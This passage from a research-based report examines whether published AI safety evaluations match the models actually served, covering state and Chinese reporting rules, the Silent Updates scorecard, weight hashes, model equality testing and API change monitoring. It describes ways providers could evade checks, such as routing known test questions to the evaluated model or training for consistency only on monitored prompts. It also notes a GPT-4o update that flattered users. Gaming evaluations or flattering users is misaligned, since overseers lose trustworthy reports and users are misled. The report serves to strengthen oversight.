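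The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. For a retired model, these would include test results and the record of the decision to release it. An auditor can usually check whether a company followed its own procedures without running the model, so a developer could reasonably argue that access to the weights is not reasonably necessary.

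*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit "relatively modest" because it checks whether the developer follows its own framework, but does not evaluate a model's abilities or whether its safeguards are adequate. An audit is therefore easier to pass if the framework is vague, and xAI's framework gives an auditor less to measure now that it has no numerical thresholds.

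Two smaller provisions of the Illinois law could help outsiders. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that developers must provide the safety summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format. Software could then compare the reports on successive versions if each report includes a fixed model identifier. A summary of the law by Carahsoft, a technology distributor, also lists a filing that developers must renew every year or after a material change, so Illinois may learn of some takeovers and renamings between audits.

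New York may also eventually require audits. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for independent audits licensed by the state.

### China's deadlines for changes and closures

Of the four, only China sets an explicit deadline for reporting that a service has closed. Its rules, translated in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), took effect on 1 March 2022 and cover algorithms that recommend, rank or generate content. A provider must file if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most public chatbots.

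Article 24 requires the provider to file within ten working days of starting the service, update the filing within ten working days of a change to the filed information, and cancel it within 20 working days of ending the service. The provider must also make suitable arrangements for the closure. The rules require the provider to display its filing number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the public information.

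According to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau, the filing includes the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text the provider proposes to make public. A new company name changes this information. New weights might not, if the service looks the same and uses the same type of algorithm. There is a good argument that a major new version makes the self-assessment out of date and so requires an update, but Article 24 sets no threshold for how large the change must be.

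According to the English text published by Digital Policy Alert, authorities can warn the provider or order it to correct the problem. If it fails to do so, or if the case is serious, they can impose a small fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). They can also suspend updates to the service, which would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

Rules on generative AI from 2023 added a security assessment and a second public list, of models. According to the Guangzhou guide, a company that offers a model to the public *files* it through the provincial internet regulator, which passes the application to the national one. A company that builds a public service on someone else's filed model, for example through an API, *registers* the service instead.

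In April 2024, the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published its list of filed generative AI services and required apps that use one of them to show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product details page. Users can then look up who filed the model, even if the app is from another company and has an unrelated brand. None of the three American laws requires such a label.

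### Looking up Ernie Bot under its new name

The Chinese search company Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot (Wenxin Yiyan in Chinese) to the public in August 2023. In September 2024, it renamed the app Wen Xiaoyan but kept the name Wenxin, or Ernie in English, for its models.

The regulator's April 2024 list includes Wenxin Yiyan, filed by a Baidu company. The name Wen Xiaoyan isn't on it, because the regulator published the list five months before the renaming. A user can still match the renamed app directly to the original entry if the label in the app gives the model's filed name and number, as the 2024 rule requires. Filing numbers from that period contain a place, the model's name and a date, so Baidu's still includes "WenXinYiYan".

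Without the label, a reader can still find Baidu by the name of the filing company, but a large company may have several filed models and algorithms, and the list alone does not show which of them a renamed app uses. The search is harder still for English-speaking readers because "Ernie Bot" is a brand name, not a translation of either Chinese name.

Users can therefore match the old and new names through China's label, but they can't identify the version of the model. Baidu has released several generations of Ernie since 2023. From a filing number issued that year, a user can learn which model family the regulator reviewed, but not whether the weights now answering questions resemble the ones it reviewed.

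The register also gives the public little information. Liu (2025) argues in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that China's algorithm filing system lacks a proper disclosure mechanism and leaves the required content unclear. Providers submit a self-assessment, but the public lists mainly identify the company, the service and the filing. A regulator may therefore have the documents needed to compare two versions of a service, but outsiders do not.

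Whether a change of owner shows up in the register depends on the deal. If Birch buys Alder's shares, Alder remains the provider and its filing can stay the same. If Birch takes over the service itself, the provider's name changes. Article 24 has no special procedure for this, but the deadlines suggest that Birch would have to file within ten working days of starting to provide the service, and Alder would have to cancel its own filing within 20 working days of stopping.

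The table compares what each event triggers. "Nothing" means the event itself creates no duty to report, although existing duties may continue. The New York and Illinois entries apply from January 2027, and Illinois's audits from 2028.

| Event | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | report by the release date if the change is substantial | report by the release date if the change is substantial | report by the release date if the change is substantial; annual audit | updated filing within 10 working days if the filed information changes |
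| Renaming | nothing | renewed registration if a business name changes; probably nothing for a product name | renewed filing if the change is material | updated filing within 10 working days if a filed name changes |
| Transfer of the model to another company | nothing | renewed registration, but no rule making the buyer responsible | renewed filing if the change is material | probably a new filing by the buyer and cancellation by the seller |
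| Closure | nothing | nothing | no known notice rule; the annual audit should still cover the months in service | cancelled filing within 20 working days |

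## An audit of whether evaluations match the models in service

Laws and company policies on AI safety mostly assume that a published evaluation describes the model customers are using. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked whether outsiders can confirm this using public documents and ordinary API access. They found no way to do so for any of the nine providers they examined.

### Nine providers and 29 questions

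Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, retirement policies and the link between safety tests and particular versions. They examined nine providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also examined seven hosts, which are services that run models from several developers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

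One rater scored every company and recorded the evidence for each answer. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores, but did not score the companies independently, so it is unclear how often two raters would have agreed. When two members of Wang's team independently scored companies on the White House commitments, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

| What the provider offers | Providers |
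|---|---|
| version identifiers in the API | 9 of 9 |
| a public change log | 8 of 9 |
| numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| a documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| notes on behaviour changes in existing models | 3 of 9 |
| a list of the snapshots behind its aliases | 2 of 9 |
| a safety report that names the evaluated snapshot | 1 of 9, in part |
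| a usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 of 9 |
| a way to confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies publish substantial safety results. The zeros mean only that outsiders can't connect those results to the model behind the API.

Anthropic came closest to matching its evaluations to the model in service. It states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, and the model's identifier refers to fixed weights. For some dangerous capabilities, however, Anthropic reported the highest score among several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. That is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those figures don't all describe the model on sale.

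The zero in the last row depends on a strict reading of the question. In the scoring guide, Abraham and Bucknall ask whether an outsider can match the API model to a published evaluation using public information, and Anthropic arguably passes that test for Opus 4.7. In the body of the paper, they also ask for a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and filters in service are the ones that were evaluated, and no provider offers one.

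The paper also has some minor inconsistencies, none of which changes its main finding. Abraham and Bucknall write that four of nine providers document behaviour changes, but also give the count as three. They call Cohere the highest-scoring provider, which is true only in percentage terms. Cohere earned 22 of 35 available points (62.9%), and OpenAI earned 23 of 37 (62.2%). They also describe Anthropic's naming of its snapshot as partial but award it a full point.

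### GPT-5 and deepseek-chat

GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the study. In its system card, OpenAI reports safety results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but the API uses names such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The card doesn't identify the dated snapshot that produced the results, so an auditor who queries the August snapshot can't tell whether the published scores apply to it.

ChatGPT users have even less information about which model they are using. Seven of the nine providers run both a chatbot and an API, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. OpenAI changed GPT-5 in ChatGPT twice within two months of its release, so the name "GPT-5" did not identify which version a user had talked to.

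OpenAI could fix much of this by printing a snapshot identifier beside each set of results. Auditors would still have to trust that the API serves that snapshot, but they would know which one to test.

The alias `deepseek-chat` has been available since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases behind it over nineteen months, or about one every two months. A customer who tested the service at the start and kept the alias in its software would have used all ten.

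DeepSeek recorded these changes in its public release notes, so they were not silent updates by the study's definition. The Scorecard covers what companies disclose, so it can't measure how often they change a model without telling anyone. Outsiders can measure that only by testing the models themselves.

### The same model on different hosts

A model can also behave differently, or stay in service longer, when customers buy it from another company.

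| Model | Difference between services |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic retired it on 20 April 2026; AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later |
| Cohere's `command-r-03-2024` | Cohere retired it on 15 September 2025; AWS Bedrock kept it until 19 August 2026, 338 days later |
| GPT-5 models | Azure OpenAI adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have |
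| OpenAI's `gpt-oss-120b` | Together AI states the numerical precision it uses; Groq does not |

The last row concerns *quantisation*, storing a model's weights with less numerical precision. This makes the model cheaper to run but can slightly change its answers. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed the precision of each model. Abraham and Bucknall reasonably conclude that the others could do the same.

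Claude 3 Haiku's longer service on Bedrock gave researchers almost five more months to rerun old tests, but it also meant that a regulator who saw Anthropic's retirement notice could not assume that businesses had stopped using the model. On Azure, a test of harmful requests measures the model and Microsoft's filter together. For both reasons, an auditor should record the host as well as the snapshot.

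### What a successor can inherit from an old evaluation

When a provider replaces a model, a customer doesn't have to start its evaluation over. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that an update reopens only the parts of the evaluation's argument that depend on what changed. But a shared product name or version family is not evidence that the new model behaves like the old one.

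| Part of the evaluation | After the model is replaced |
|---|---|
| Definition of the task and rules for choosing cases | reusable if the task is the same |
| Reference answers and scoring rules | usually reusable |
| Evidence on unchanged parts of the workflow | often reusable |
| Results for the model's answers | new tests needed if the model changed materially |
| Evidence that staff catch the model's errors | reusable only if the errors are of a similar kind |

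Reynolds describes a hypothetical law firm that uses AI to draft research memos. The firm tests one fixed version on 200 requests about employment termination clauses. After lawyers review the memos, one still contains a substantive defect. With 95% confidence, the true defect rate is below 2.35%, within the firm's limit of 3%.

If the provider then replaces the model, the firm can keep its scoring rules and the lists of legal authorities that each memo should cite. It needs drafts from the new model, and it should recheck the lawyers' review. Suppose the old model's typical mistake was inventing a citation, which a lawyer can easily catch, and the new model's is leaving out an important case. The new model might make fewer mistakes, yet more of them could reach clients. If the firm used the old requests to adjust its prompts, it also needs some new ones, because the old ones would make the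 system look better than it is.

Comparing average scores can also miss differences between models. Suppose a new model scores 20 points higher than its predecessor on half of 100 questions and 20 points lower on the other half. The average is the same, but every result has changed. On a safety test, the new model could be better at refusing questions about explosives and worse at refusing questions about poisons. Reynolds therefore recommends that developers keep results for individual questions, with controlled access where the material is sensitive.

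A developer can make reuse much easier by stating exactly what it tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. One criterion addresses the gap between evaluated and deployed models. At a minimum, a developer must state which versions it tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and which safeguards were active. For full credit, a developer that tested only other versions must also estimate how their capabilities differ from the released model's.

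For example, Alder might report that it tested `finch-0502` without filters but released `finch-0610`, which scored three points higher on a related biology benchmark. Readers would then know that the published results could understate what the released model can do. STREAM also accepts a short description in words, since there is no established way to measure the difference.

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, gives credit only for information in the report itself, not for references to an earlier document, which OpenAI uses in some addenda. This makes reports longer but saves readers from reconstructing a test from several cards. STREAM does not assess whether the tests were good, and readers still have to trust the developer's account of which version it released.

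Inconsistent names make old results harder to reuse even when they are public. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. They found the same model listed as `gpt-4`, `gpt-4-0613` and "OpenAI GPT-4", and built a system that links such variants. This makes results easier to find, but linking names carelessly could hide the difference between an alias and a snapshot. They also found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result.

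### Identifying weights with a hash

A *hash* is a short string that a program calculates from a file. In practice, changing even one weight in a model's file always changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash.

Replicate uses hashes to identify the models it hosts:

1. It calculates a hash from the contents of each deployed version and uses it as that version's identifier.
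2. An evaluator records the hash alongside the test results.
3. A later user requests the version with the same hash. If Replicate is running what it lists, the user gets an exact copy of what the evaluator tested.

Replicate also keeps old versions available, so an update doesn't break the link. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other company in the study.

Customers still have to trust the host, because they see a hash and an answer but not the computation that connects them. A dishonest host could display one model's hash and run another. A new hash also doesn't mean that behaviour has changed, since saving the same weights in a different file format would change the hash.

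Developers of closed models could print a hash of the weights in each system card without revealing the weights. A regulator or court-appointed expert with access to a stored copy could recalculate the hash and compare the two. In the lawsuits over GPT-4o, a published hash would have let an expert confirm that a copy supplied by OpenAI was the one the company had evaluated. OpenAI would have needed to publish a new hash for each update.

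Special hardware can link a live answer to a hash. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement about the software and weights it is running. The customer checks the signature and compares the signed hash with the published one. Cai, Shi and colleagues tested this on one of Meta's small, downloadable Llama models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). With 64 requests running at once, total output fell by less than 3%, but the first word of an answer took 16% longer to arrive.

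This is the strongest available check, and its overhead looks acceptable, but providers have to adopt it and customers must trust the chip manufacturer. It also covers only the components in the signed statement. If the filters run elsewhere, a provider could change them without affecting the hash.

### Comparing answers with a reference model

Without a provider's cooperation, outsiders can compare the API's answers with those of a copy they trust. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text:

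1. The tester chooses about 25 prompts and collects around ten answers to each from the reference model and from the API, with the same settings.
2. For each prompt, a program compares pairs of answers and counts the positions at which both have the same *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step.
3. It calculates how similar the answers are within each group and between the two groups.
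4. It then shuffles the answers between the groups many times. If the real difference is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the API and the reference differ.

The measure of difference is the average match within the reference group, plus the average match within the API group, minus twice the average match between the two groups. Suppose answers match at 30 positions on average within each group but at only 24 between groups. The difference is then 30 + 30 − (2 × 24) = 12. If the API runs the reference model, the match between groups should also be about 30, and the difference should be close to zero.

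In trials with models the researchers had altered, the test detected a median of 77.4% of the changes. They then applied it to 31 services offering Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's released weights. A difference doesn't prove deception, because some hosts may have quantised the model and others may have had software bugs.

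Cai and colleagues were less successful when they examined harder cases. They tested several methods, mostly on quantised copies.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a program to recognise the model's style | about 50% accuracy on quantised copies, no better than guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | often gives its family, but rarely its size or precision |
| Compare benchmark scores | 78.2% for a large Llama model and 77.8% for its quantised copy |
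| Gao's test on smaller models | detects a quantised copy less than 20% of the time |
| Gao's test when a fifth of answers come from the copy | about 5% detection, the same as the false-alarm rate |

The last row shows a serious weakness. The test would almost always miss a provider that sent one request in five to a cheaper copy. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the correct model. Style classifiers work much better when the substitute comes from another model family, reaching about 98% accuracy in earlier research.

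All these comparisons need a reference. Anyone can download Llama's weights, but outsiders have no independent copy of GPT-5 or Claude. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a partial solution for relays, which are services that pass customers' requests on to a model. Its test compares a relay's answers with "fingerprints" taken from a reference service, and covers 16 models from ten families, including GPT and Claude. If the developer's own API supplies the reference, the test can expose a dishonest reseller, but it can't establish that the developer is serving the model it evaluated.

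### Monitoring an API for changes

Outsiders can also check whether an API has changed over time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) did this using *log probabilities*, which some APIs return and which show how likely each possible next token was under the model. Their program sends the letter "x" every hour and records the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the program averages them over many requests and checks for a shift too large to be noise.

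The researchers compared this method with two alternatives on 290 slightly altered copies of five models. In the table, AUC is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher difference score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
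| Gao's comparison of answers | 0.670 | $146 |

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 services from ten providers over more than four months, though they monitored most for only part of that time. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. They detected one change in GPT-4o on Azure but none in the dated GPT-4o snapshot on OpenAI's own API. This fits the Scorecard's evidence that hosts differ, although the researchers had no independent record of what had actually changed. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

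The method works only if the API returns log probabilities, and just 23% of the services the researchers could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a version that needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which two different first tokens are almost equally likely, so a tiny change in the model's weights can change which one is more likely.

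To find such prompts, their program sends each random input three times and keeps those whose replies don't all start with the same token. It records how often each first token appears, then repeats the prompts later to see whether the pattern has changed. The researchers tried this on 131 services. They report that it is about as accurate as methods that use log probabilities and costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests.

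The program needs to set the temperature as low as possible, so it may not work as designed on the October 2026 version of Anthropic's API, which has no temperature setting. A provider that changes its API for other reasons can therefore still make outside monitoring harder.

Monitoring also can't identify the cause of a change, since new weights, a revised system prompt or different chips may each trigger an alarm. It may miss some changes to filters or to later parts of an answer. An alarm is a reason to run safety tests, but it doesn't show whether the model has become more dangerous. Most importantly, monitoring only compares the service with how it behaved when monitoring began. If the provider was already serving something other than the evaluated model, a year without an alarm would show only that it had kept serving that other version.

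A developer could fill that gap by recording these figures during its safety tests and publishing them with the system card. Outsiders would then have a baseline from the evaluated model. They would still depend on the developer's honesty, but a later mismatch would be much easier to notice and question.

### Three triggers for disclosure and new tests

Laws often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining which behaviour counts. The EU's compute threshold for modifications is more precise, but it doesn't capture a new system prompt, which uses no training compute. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead.

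| Trigger | Examples | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | a large shift in benchmark scores or refusals; a new dangerous capability | run a full new evaluation |
| Drift | answers to a large fixed set of prompts move beyond a set limit | update the documentation |
| Component | a new system prompt, filter, router or tool | log the change publicly within a set period |

The component trigger is the most practical, because the provider knows when it has changed a filter or a router and doesn't need to measure anything. A public log of the date of each change and the component affected would also help outsiders interpret an alarm from their own monitoring. Providers could reasonably keep some details private, since a precise description of a filter might help people evade it.

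The capability trigger, like OpenAI's rule on unexpectedly capable updates, is partly circular because only testing can show whether a version needs a full test. Running a short set of tests after every model update would make the trigger workable. These tests should compare the new version with the last fully evaluated one, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed.

Choosing the limits is harder. Abraham and Bucknall leave open how to calibrate them and which behaviours matter most. A drift limit that is too low will produce frequent false alarms. A weekly test with a false-alarm rate of 5% would report two or three changes a year in a model that had not changed. A limit high enough to avoid this could miss a small but dangerous shift.

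Providers could also train their models to behave consistently on the test prompts while their behavior changes on others. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing the test prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders a secret set, but acknowledge that neither would fully prevent gaming. Replacing prompts also makes results harder to compare over time, so a regulator would need to keep some unchanged and secret.

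The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users passed OpenAI's usual safety tests, so it would probably not have met the proposal's capability trigger. A drift test with enough ordinary conversations might have caught it, but the proposal would then have required OpenAI only to update its documentation. The proposal would be stronger if a large drift also required safety tests of the behaviour that had changed.

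### Terms of service that restrict outside testing

Providers' contracts may discourage outsiders from running these tests. Abraham and Bucknall found restrictions at six of the nine providers. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to compete with them, which could arguably cover some tests. Among the hosts, Together AI also prohibits benchmarking.

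Counting all six as restrictive is a cautious choice. A university that measures how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests isn't obviously building a competitor, and independent researchers regularly publish such tests. But uncertainty about the terms can deter a small organisation, because losing access would end its research. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a rule on competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct rival, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic.

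Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing in the public interest. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. The notice should come after the test, because a dishonest provider warned in advance could send the tester's requests to the correct model. The condition on commercial purpose also needs care, because paid auditors may do the same work as academics. If the safe harbour excluded them, they would need permission from the companies they examine.
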